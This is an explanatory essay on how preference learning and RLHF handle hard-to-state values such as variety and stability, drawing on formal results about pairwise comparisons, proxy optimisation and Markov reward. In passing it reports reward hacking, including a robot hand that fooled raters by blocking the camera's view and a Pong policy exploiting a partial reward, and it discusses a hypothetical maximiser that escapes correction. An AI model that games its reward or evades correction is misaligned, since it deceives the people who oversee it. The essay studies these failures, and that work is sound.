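# Learning hard-to-articulate human values, such as stability and variety, from preference data

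## How machines learn from choices, and which values people cannot state

Preference learning fits a model of what people want to data about their choices, ratings or behaviour. Recommendation services use it to pick songs and films, and chatbot developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one whose answers people like. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the machine-learning methods back to revealed preference, a long-standing theory in economics that one can learn a person's goals from what the person does. The theory is attractive wherever people cannot say what they want, but it is less clear whether it works for diffuse values, such as wanting variety, wanting familiar things to last, or having taste. People hold such values over months or across a whole collection of things,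 while the data usually record one small choice at a time.

### Judging instead of specifying

The method took its now standard form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which looked for a way to train machines on goals that are hard to define. It is hard to specify, in terms of a robot's sensor readings, what counts as a clean table or a properly scrambled egg, and a simple formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but is not what the person wanted. People also cannot demonstrate how a machine with many joints and an inhuman body should move, but they can often recognise the right movement when they see it. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to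 give them consistent numerical scores. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such judgments, collected in less than an hour, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a scoring rule for a backflip by hand.

A judgment that one of two options is better is a pairwise comparison. To turn a pile of comparisons into something a machine can aim at, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and makes the chance of a choice depend on the scores:

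P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the difference between the scores matters. If lasagne scores 2 and lentil soup scores 1, the model predicts that people choose the lasagne in 73% of comparisons. It would predict the same for scores of 12 and 11. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

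Real choices can contradict the formula's predictions. If lasagne scores one point above soup, and soup one point above curry, the formula predicts that lasagne will beat curry in 88% of comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what happens when choices don't fit the formula. The fitting procedure still returns the scores whose predictions are closest to the actual choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Those predictions can still be far from the actual rates. For example, a person might pick soup over curry, curry over lasagne and lasagne over soup, each seven times in ten. If all the pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair. The fitted scores then give no sign that the person's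 preferences formed a cycle.

Language models have far too many possible answers to score each one separately, so developers use a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to score any output, including outputs nobody has compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Developers take a copy of the language model, add a final layer that produces a single number as the score, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, this raises the score of the answer the rater preferred and lowers the score of the other.

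### What training does with the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The system in training is the policy, which one can think of as a probability distribution over outputs. Developers do not let the policy pursue the score without restraint. They maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

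where the reference model is the model as it was before preference training. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over outputs that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produced. The weight β sets the price of departing. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

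This objective has an exact solution:

optimal probability of an output = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In words: start from how likely the output was before, multiply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an updating of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The same formula underlies direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which trains the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as the method's key idea. Skipping the reward model therefore does not change the ideal end point.

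The formula can turn a moderate preference into near-certainty. Suppose a model that suggests dinners originally proposed soup 50% of the time, curry 30% and lasagne 20%. Suppose also that lasagne earns one point more reward than either of the others, which corresponds to people choosing it in 73% of comparisons. With β at 1, the trained model suggests lasagne 40% of the time. With β at 0.25 the figure is 93%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%, though nobody said they wanted lasagne every night. Soup and curry have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of five to three throughout. Any spread that remains among equally rewarded options comes from the reference model.

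Even an accurate reward model can lead to too much lasagne. Korbak and colleagues argue that if one maximises reward with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly and that output really is the best one. People would still not want a model that produces only that output. The penalty prevents this collapse by keeping the policy close to the old distribution, which may not have the variety people want. Spreading probability across several dishes also doesn't guarantee a varied week. In the example with β at 1, a model that draws each suggestion afresh will propose lasagne on both of two given evenings about one time in six.

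### Tacit knowledge and mistaken reasons

The case for learning from choices rests on the claim that people can recognise what they cannot define. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may keep her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. Medical students who have memorised the symptoms of a disease still need practice at the bedside before they can identify it. People can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description they give of him fits millions of others. British police at the time had witnesses assemble likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but could use the result only as one clue among others.

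Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on the details while attending to the whole. A pianist who concentrates on each finger loses track of the piece, and someone who attends to the separate signs of a mood may stop seeing the mood. Asking people to list the criteria behind a value may therefore disturb the judgment they are trying to describe. Polanyi also observed that pointing at examples, as one does when teaching a word, leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by an effort of intelligence. A set of comparisons also teaches by example, so it leaves a similar gap. Whether a network bridges that gap as a person would has to be tested, because the examples alone cannot guarantee it.

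Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge and skill, and extending his idea to values is a small further step. Here, a tacit value means something that guides a person's judgments but that the person cannot state precisely. For example, an editor has a tacit value if she reliably picks the better of two paragraphs but her stated rules would not reproduce her picks. Researchers can measure the articulability gap, which is how much such rules miss.

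People may also state reasons fluently and get them wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, and a similar study of 378 people judging nightgowns also showed a preference for items on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played any part when the interviewers asked about it directly. People can also credit something that had no effect. In another of their studies, students read an episode from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the episode's emotional impact, but the two groups' ratings showed no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson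 concluded that people often explain their judgments by consulting a general theory of what would plausibly cause them, and that these explanations are correct when the theory happens to be right.

The evidence supports less than is often claimed. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, that some other factor may have mattered more to their choices, and that none of the studies shows that people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects that sceptics mistake the target of introspection. It argues that the cause of a decision is different from the process of deciding, so an error about the cause does not show that people misperceive the process. This objection matters less for preference learning than for the theory of mind, because a designer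 mostly wants a stated reason to predict the next choice.

The stocking study gives a reason to distrust what people say about their preferences and to watch what they choose instead. But it also weakens the case for using choices as evidence, because the choices followed the layout of the table. A model fitted to them would learn that the right-most pair is superior. The designer can shuffle the positions to average this effect away, but that works only for influences that somebody has thought of.

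### Variety and stability

People who want variety want things to differ across a set or over time. Someone who asks for ten names for a café does not want ten near-copies of the best one, and someone whose favourite dish is lasagne does not want it seven nights running. People who want stability want things they rely on or cherish to persist, or to change only slowly or with their consent. They may be irritated when an update moves a familiar button, or hope the corner bakery will still be there next year even if they seldom buy bread there. The same person can want variety in some things and stability in others, such as new novels every month and the same chair to read them in.

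Neither stability nor variety is a property of a single item. Whether lasagne is a good idea tonight depends on yesterday's dinner, and whether a new button is an improvement depends partly on where people have learned to reach. Such values are inseparable, meaning that how they apply to one decision depends on other decisions. They also illustrate why preferences differ from values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference is only an ordering of two options and doesn't include the reason one ranks higher. People construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice, so a record of those preferences may be a poor guide to how they would choose in a new situation.

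A wish for variety, disagreement between people, and inconsistency in one person's answers can all produce the same preference data. Suppose a music service offers its listeners jazz or folk, and overall they choose each exactly half of the time. Half of the listeners may always want jazz and the other half folk, each listener may hardly care and answer at random, or every listener may want whichever they did not hear last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the pooled choices gives jazz and folk equal scores in all three cases. But the service should give each listener their favourite in the first case, play either genre in the second, and alternate in the third.

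Both disagreement and inconsistency are common in real data. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. These figures do not show how much of the disagreement was real difference of opinion and how much was carelessness. Christiano and colleagues built carelessness into their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. An engineer who treats all unexplained variation as this kind of error will also discard evidence that people want variety. The wish for variety is the subject here; how to serve people who disagree is a separate problem with its own large literature.

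### Where a value can get lost

A value that people hold can fail to reach the trained system because of the question they were asked, the model fitted to their answers, or the optimisation against that model. Casper and colleagues' survey similarly divides the problems of RLHF into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

Preference data cannot capture a value if none of the available answers express it. A person choosing between two dinners cannot say that either would be fine if they hadn't already had it twice this week. Users comparing two redesigns of an app cannot choose to keep the current design. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters could not distinguish this from a real grasp. Similarly,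 raters who see only a second or two of behaviour cannot judge anything that becomes apparent only over months.

A fitted model misses a value that people's answers reflect if its formula cannot represent that value. The 2017 robot experiments scored each clip by adding up the rewards of its moments, so rearranging those moments would not change the predicted choice. Tan and colleagues point out that rewards added up over time cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise, or the value of a coherent story, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. For example, a Bradley-Terry model can learn that people tire of lasagne if the description of tonight's choice includes the past week's dinners. But somebody has to think of including those dinners, and then collect comparisons in which they differ.

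Optimisation can lose what the model has captured fairly well, as when the 73% majority for lasagne led to lasagne every night. It also magnifies earlier losses. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the learned reward for the video game Pong captured only part of the goal. In some runs, the policy that maximised this reward learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The same gap in the reward would have done little harm if the reward had been used only to rank a few human games.

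The first cases below are a thought experiment about a future without boredom and a formal problem about rules that govern many decisions at once. The next cases cover the loss of variety in language models and attempts to restore it. The rest cover snack choices and listening logs, a robot that must not break a vase, ChatGPT's 2025 updates, professional taste, and methods for putting unstated values into words.

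## The boredom argument: what an optimiser does when one value is left out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI risk research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a mind with almost all of human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. He expected it to replay a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it could reach. The example supports his wider claim that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain almost nothing of worth.

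### The premises

The argument assumes that a mind could have nearly all human values but lack one. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible because human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and other minds need not share it.

The agent also has to be a maximiser, which does whatever ranks highest under its goals, and those goals must value each experience separately. If a day of the best experience is worth 10 and a day of the next best is worth 9, a thousand days of the best are worth 10,000, and replacing one of them with the next best lowers the total to 9,999. Only a goal that made a day's value depend on earlier days could change this, and the imagined mind has no such goal.

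There must then be a best experience, or at least one that the agent no longer expects to improve on by enough to justify more searching. The agent must also have the power to reshape the future, with nobody able to correct it. Finally, the resulting future must be nearly worthless by human standards, even though each moment is excellent on its own. Without this last premise, the argument shows only that the future would be worse than it could have been.

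Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be this damaging, though not that every omission would be. His other examples are a mind that seeks the feeling of discovery or love without any real discovery or lover, and a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

Boredom is also hard to specify. A simple rule against repetition would be wrong, since people do not want to tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, and they may want to keep some high-level habits for life, such as forming beliefs from evidence. Yet changing the colour of a few pixels does not make a video game new. Yudkowsky suggested that people should seek novelty at a middle level, in activities that can still teach them something, while keeping the low-level processes that support those activities and the high-level ones that make up who they are. Even this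 may not fit everyone, because some people happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Boredom is a good example of a tacit value because most people can tell when something has become repetitive, but few could state the rule they are applying.

### Would any capable agent get bored?

One objection is that boredom is useful enough that nobody needs to build it in. An agent that gets stuck doing one thing will miss better options, so any agent capable of doing science or building spaceships should learn to move on when an activity stops producing results. A gold-mining machine would never tire of digging holes that yield gold, but it would drop a line of research that produced nothing.

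Yudkowsky answers that exploring becomes less useful over time, but human boredom doesn't fade in the same way. Say someone will eat out on 1,000 evenings in a town with 20 restaurants whose food never changes, and one visit is enough to judge each. If she cares only about the total quality of her dinners, a sensible plan is to try every restaurant once and spend the other 980 evenings at the best. Early on, finding a slightly better restaurant improves hundreds of dinners, while on the last evening it improves one at most. Most people would want a change long before the end, even with nothing left to find out. Yudkowsky thinks evolution may have given humans boredom because it made them explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake.

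Critics answer that the search ends only because the example assumes it does. The real world is large and keeps changing, and where agents compete, those that stop learning may lose to those that continue. This is a fair point about an agent's methods, and Yudkowsky's scenario seems to assume an agent without serious rivals. But searching for better methods need not lead to more varied results. A manufacturer can keep improving its machines while making identical paperclips. Similarly, an agent could investigate everything that helps it produce the best experience and still produce only that one.

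A later online discussion considered whether boredom is a basic motive even in people. One side held that it mostly serves other values, because it leads people to find useful things to do, show what they can do and build social ties. On this view, an otherwise human-like AI that never got bored would be bad at open-ended tasks, and so unlikely to take over the world. The other side distinguished why a motive evolved from a person's own reasons. Fear of heights evolved because falls kill, but people do not become afraid by working out that a fall would interfere with their plans, and they would feel the fear even where it served no purpose. On this account, boredom is likewise unpleasant in itself and belongs to the same drive as curiosity. An engineer interested only in performance might therefore give a machine boredom early in its training and let it fade once the machine had learned better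 ways of deciding when to explore.

Neither side had experiments to settle the question, but the answer matters for preference learning. If people dislike repetition only because it keeps them from other things they want, a capable system that learned those other things might provide variety as a by-product. If they also dislike repetition for itself, the system has to learn that dislike too. The example of the diner who has tried every restaurant favours the second view, though a full account of her case would need a model of satiation, which is how enjoyment falls with repetition and later recovers.

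### Why an omitted attribute declines

A much more ordinary mechanism can produce a similar result, even if no single experience is best. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal, the proxy, includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but a shared limit, such as money or attention, prevents her from having unlimited amounts of them all. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

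Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, diversity takes more effort and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True value is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the sum of the two in the proxy raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever pair of attributes they chose for the proxy.

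In a smaller example of the same stages, quality and variety share a budget of 10. True value is √quality + √variety, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The service starts with 3 units of each and maximises quality alone. The last column of the table shows the result if true value were √(quality × variety) instead, where neither is worth anything without the other.

| Stage | Quality | Variety | √quality + √variety | √(quality × variety) |
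|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.00 |
| Unused budget spent | 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 4.58 |
| Variety shrinking | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Variety almost gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 0.99 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.00 |

The service first spends the four unused units on quality, and true value (the sum of the roots) rises from 3.46 to 4.38. After that, it can raise quality only by taking units away from variety. True value falls slowly at first, is back to 3.46 only when about a tenth of a unit of variety is left, and ends at 3.16 when none is left. Someone who checked the service during the first stage would see the proxy and true value rising together and might conclude that the proxy was sound.

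Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. As long as some variety remains, the robot can trade a little of it for higher quality. The result holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. They add that this is not necessarily bad, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable.

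Their main theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of value, the states that are feasible and at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy allows the robot to optimise for ever while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

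Compactness is a technical condition, so the researchers give more intuitive assumptions that guarantee it. Value and resource use must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and each unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed minimum of resources. The value gained per unit of resource must also never rise as an attribute grows, and must eventually shrink towards zero. Under these assumptions, the robot keeps putting resources into things that matter less and less, and takes those resources from things that still matter.

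Variety fits this theorem imperfectly because it has a floor, which the service reaches when every recommendation is the same. Unlimited loss better suits something like community well-being, which can go from good to absent to terrible. For variety, the argument depends on how bad complete sameness would be, which the mathematics does not settle. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the two values, a service that drops variety still delivers about 70% of the best possible total. If the two values are multiplied, it delivers nothing, and Yudkowsky's argument needs something close to this second case.

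One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it found it. Gains in a suitably chosen proxy are then real gains. In the small example, quality would rise to 7, variety would stay at 3, and value would remain at 4.38. This is difficult because the robot must protect many attributes that nobody has listed. The KL penalty in language-model training is roughly similar, but it does not specifically protect variety.

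Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy as the world changes, always naming the attributes that currently offer the most value per unit of resource. With quality at 7 and variety at 3, an extra unit of variety is worth more, so she would make variety the goal until the two were even. The guarantee requires that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and lets her change the goal. She also has to notice when the recommendations have become monotonous, but she doesn't have to foresee it. For a tacit value, this is much easier than writing a complete list in advance.

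### How fragile is a learned value?

Both the thought experiment and the theorem leave a value out entirely, and sceptics doubt that learning usually fails this way. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a program trained on many photographs will generate faces with nostrils, even if they are slightly off. A system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many situations might likewise get boredom roughly right without anybody having to remember it. Yudkowsky's position leaves some room for this, because he defines the idea that human values take a lot of information to specify, in *Complexity of value*, as applying to an AI that must act rightly without looking at humans any further.

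The small example gives the sceptics some support. If the proxy is √quality + ½√variety, which gives variety half its proper weight, the service settles on 8 units of quality and 2 of variety, with a true value of 4.24, about 5% below the best. Even with a tenth of the proper weight, the person ends up about where she started. But a proxy with the wrong shape can do more harm than one with the wrong weights. The proxy quality + 0.9 × variety looks nearly right at the even split, where an extra unit of either is equally valuable. The service still drives variety to zero, because another unit of quality always adds slightly more to the proxy. A strong optimiser may also exploit errors in a learned goal that ordinary use would never expose.

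The comparison with faces has another weakness when the value is variety. Photographs of faces include the nostrils, but records of separate dinner choices may not show which dinners were eaten in the same week, and collecting more records of the same kind will not add that information. A system that learns from these records can then leave variety out completely, which the sceptics consider unlikely.

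They also question whether an AI would lock in its values before anybody could correct it. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify them and change what they are used for, so the outcome depends on whether people make corrections quickly enough. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from most people's, while laws and social pressure partly restrain them. On this view, fragility depends largely on the size and speed of competing forces, which a thought experiment cannot measure.

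The essay *Varieties of Doom* also rejects the idea that the future must be either wonderful or worthless. Its author guesses that a successor species descended from models trained on human culture would achieve about 70% of the future's potential value, even if it had killed off humanity, which the author considers an atrocity. This guess assumes that the successor keeps learning actively and has human-like rewards, so it does not cover a mind with every human value except boredom.

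### Knowing that repetition is dull

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models' ability to discuss what people find good or bad should change MIRI's view of the problem. He separated producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can from getting an AI to pursue the outcomes it rates as good. On his reading, MIRI's researchers had expected both tasks to be hard. He concluded that the first was easier than they had thought, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended. Developers might soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

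In the usual reply, as Barnett recounts it, MIRI's researchers never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and thought the main difficulty was making it care about them. Defenders of this reply argue that the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals, since an AI that reasons badly will fail at many tasks, while one that is indifferent to human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics. Critics answer that developers can supply the missing correction in training by penalising bad behaviour as well as bad predictions. It remains unclear whether the good behaviour will carry over to situations that training did not cover.

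Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he grants that the model might only predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally. He also accepts that success with GPT-4 does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align. People disagree partly because some use "human values" to mean what humans say when asked, while others mean what humans would endorse after ideal reflection. GPT-4's answers are much better evidence about the first than the second.

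A language model can correctly describe people's wish for variety and still not act on it, even if it has no hidden motives. It may explain why people do not want lasagne seven nights running, yet suggest lasagne every time someone asks for a dinner idea. Researchers have since measured a loss of output diversity after preference training. Barnett's proposal would not automatically prevent this, because much depends on what developers ask the model to evaluate. If they ask about each dinner separately, it may approve lasagne all seven times. They would have to ask about the week's dinners as a whole to bring the wish for variety into training.

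## Values about a whole pattern of decisions: the trolley rule and the limits of pairwise comparison

Asking someone about one dinner at a time can fail to reveal that she wants a varied week. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove that some values can't be learned from such questions, however many are asked. They study automated rules for decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney or how to divide food among food banks. Designers often learn these rules by showing a person one case at a time and asking which of two outcomes she prefers. Flanigan and Si consider only one person's values, so their results don't depend on disagreement between people.

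### Ranking whole rules

Flanigan and Si's running example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups of people and someone must choose which to spare. A decision rule determines which group is spared for every pair that might come up. A person may want the rule to spare as many people as possible, to spare her own family, and to avoid harming some protected group disproportionately. Flanigan and Si call each of these a priority and define it as a ranking of all possible rules from best to worst. They represent the ranking by giving each rule a number, its utility under that priority. For the number of people spared, the utility can be the share of cases in which the rule spares the larger group. For proportionality, it can be the negative sum of the squared gaps between each group's share of the harm and its ideal share. A rule's overall utility is the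 weighted sum of its utilities under all the priorities, with one weight for each priority.

To find out what a priority implies for a single case, one changes the rule's answer in that case and holds its answers in all other cases (the background) fixed. A priority is perfectly separable if the resulting change in utility is the same for every background. The wish to spare more people is perfectly separable, because sparing five people instead of two is an equal improvement whatever the rule does elsewhere. A priority is inseparable if the background can reverse which answer is better. Proportionality is inseparable, because it gives a reason to spare a group's members now if the group has borne most of the harm in other cases, and a reason not to spare them if it has borne very little.

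Someone who answers a question about one case usually doesn't know the background. Flanigan and Si assume that, for each priority, she considers what it would recommend under every possible background and combines these recommendations into one, for example by averaging. They assume she then weighs her priorities against each other. They leave the method of combining largely open but require it to treat all backgrounds alike.

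In this framework, the Bradley-Terry model describes a person who can always decide and whose priorities are all perfectly separable, meaning that no case affects the value of another. Flanigan and Si prove that such a person's answers are exactly those of a model that scores each outcome in each case, and that every model of this type corresponds to some such person. The rule that is best by the scores is also best by her priorities. This is because the utility of a whole rule is a sum of contributions from single cases, and each contribution can serve as a score. A designer who fits scores to single cases therefore assumes that the person cares about nothing that spans several cases.

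### Values that leave no trace

Suppose a woman must set a rule for giving out two equally useful goods, each of which can go to her cousin or to a stranger. She gives equality 90% of the weight and family the other 10%. Equality is worth 1 if each person gets one good and 0 if one person gets both. If the stranger is getting the other good, equality counts in favour of giving this one to the cousin, and if the cousin is getting the other, it counts equally strongly in favour of the stranger. These effects cancel, so her answers about either good depend only on family, and she leans towards her cousin both times.

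A learner that fits scores to these answers will give both goods to the cousin. By her own priorities, this rule is worth 0.10. Giving one good to each person is worth 0.95, and the worst rule, giving both to the stranger, is worth 0. The more weight she puts on equality, the closer the learned rule's value comes to that of the worst rule.

Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when it supports one answer in half of the backgrounds and the opposite answer, equally strongly, in the other half. They prove that removing all such priorities from a person would not change her answers, except perhaps how noisy they are. A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem. Even if it allows for the possibility that the woman cares about equality, her answers about single goods are compatible with any weight on equality from zero to just under 100%.

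This result applies only when the cancellation is exact. Flanigan and Si show that equality, proportionality and the equal treatment of similar people can be perfectly inseparable in small examples, but they don't show that this is always the case. In a larger problem, an inseparable priority will often leave some evidence, which the learner may misread.

For example, an official has two goods to allocate between a northern and a southern district and thinks the north should ideally get 60%. The closest she can get is one each. On the squared-gap measure, that split has a utility of −0.02, giving both to the north has −0.32, and giving both to the south has −0.72. When she considers either good alone, sending it north gains 0.70 if the other good goes south and loses 0.30 if the other good goes north. The average gain is 0.20, so she favors the north for each good. The learner infers that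 she simply prefers the north and sends both goods there.

Nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if people's actual choice rates fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual training objective recovers those rates for the pairs that people compared, given enough data. The woman's answers and the official's both fit the formula perfectly, so more answers would only make the learner more certain of the wrong rule. When a person has several priorities, an inseparable one can also produce cycles and other answers that no set of scores fits. Flanigan and Si suggest that this may explain some of the apparent inconsistency in preference data.

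### Wanting two occasions to differ, or to match

Flanigan and Si write about fairness, but wishes for variety and stability can have the same structure. In an example that is not theirs, a system chooses option A or option B on each of two occasions. Nadia wants the two choices to differ, and Tom wants them to match. Neither prefers one option to the other.

| Pattern | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
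| A then A | dislikes | likes |
| A then B | likes | dislikes |
| B then A | likes | dislikes |
| B then B | dislikes | likes |

Suppose we now ask Nadia and Tom whether they would like A or B on one occasion, without telling them what will happen on the other. If A and B seem equally likely on the other occasion, neither person has a reason to prefer A or B on this one. Over many such questions, both pick A half the time, so their opposite values produce identical data. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data gives A and B equal scores for both people. Under those scores, a system that always chose A would rate as highly as one that always alternated, though Nadia would be unhappy with the first and Tom with the second. Asking them to choose between "A then A" and "A then B" would reveal the difference in their values.

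The even split depends on what Nadia and Tom expect. If A is the usual choice and Nadia assumes she'll get it on whichever occasion the question leaves out, she will answer B for both occasions. The learner then gives B a higher score and chooses it twice, the repetition she was trying to avoid. If Tom makes the same assumption, he answers A both times and happens to get what he wants. Flanigan and Si's theorem doesn't cover expectations like these, under which some backgrounds are more likely than others, but such expectations don't reliably help the learner. Stating the background in the question would help, as in "You had A yesterday. Would you like A or B today?"

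Learning preferences about whole patterns can take a huge number of questions because there are so many patterns. A catalogue of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, so asking about all of them would be feasible. But it also contains about 75 million sets of five, and almost 3 quadrillion pairs of those sets. Order doesn't matter in these sets, so a week that alternates between two styles counts the same as one that plays all of one style first.

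A designer can avoid most of these questions by assuming a simple form for the value. With 100 items, if a set is worth the sum of its items' scores plus a bonus or penalty for each pair, there are 5,050 numbers to learn. If the pair terms are replaced by a single weight on how different the items are overall, there are only 101. But each simplification requires the designer to know roughly what kind of variety people want. For example, a formula based on pairs can't represent someone who enjoys two similar songs but gets tired of them at the third.

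Flanigan and Si note that voting researchers have met the same problem in committee elections. A voter who wants a balanced committee cannot express this by judging each candidate separately, because her opinion of each one depends on who else wins. Some of these researchers look for ballots that let voters express more of their preferences.

### When the reward covers only single steps

Even a designer who knows exactly what behaviour she wants may still be unable to express it as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) studies systems that move through a series of states and take an action in each. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the state that follows, but not on anything earlier. The system maximises the total of these rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

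The designer describes her task by listing the acceptable policies. A reward expresses the list if every policy on it earns the highest possible total and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues prove that for some environments and some lists, no Markov reward can do this. They prove the same when the designer describes the task in more detail, by ranking either policies or whole sequences of actions.

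One of their examples has two states with two possible actions in each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action both times. In terms of dinners, any plan for two evenings is acceptable except lasagne twice. Suppose that soup twice, soup then lasagne, and lasagne then soup all earn the highest total. Then lasagne must be as good as soup on each evening, so lasagne twice also earns the highest total, even though the designer wanted to exclude it.

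Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may earn different totals as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This works for the two dinners if soup earns slightly more than lasagne on both evenings. But a system that maximises this reward will serve soup twice, which avoids the forbidden plan with no variety.

Nadia's wish is harder to express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If the first action doesn't affect the next state, even the looser standard cannot be met. The rewards for "A then B" and "B then A" together are the same four numbers as the rewards for "A then A" and "B then B", so the two mixed plans cannot both earn more than the two matching ones.

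One remedy is to include the history in the description of each state, as with adding the past week's dinners to a Bradley-Terry model. Abel and colleagues warn that history-based rewards are hard to learn because the number of histories grows so fast. With 100 dishes, a system that remembers the last four dinners has to distinguish 100 million histories. Another approach is to keep several rewards separate instead of adding them into one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can characterise any set of policies that involve no randomness, but it gives no procedure for checking whether a given number of rewards is enough.

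Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable single reward or show that none exists. The algorithms are useful to a designer who can list the acceptable policies, but for a tacit value, someone would have to discover that list first.

### Forced answers under inner conflict

Even a person whose priorities are all separable may find a comparison impossible to answer. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where no priority gives much reason to choose either option, from conflict, where strong reasons support both options. They illustrate indifference with a trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and conflict with one that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers.

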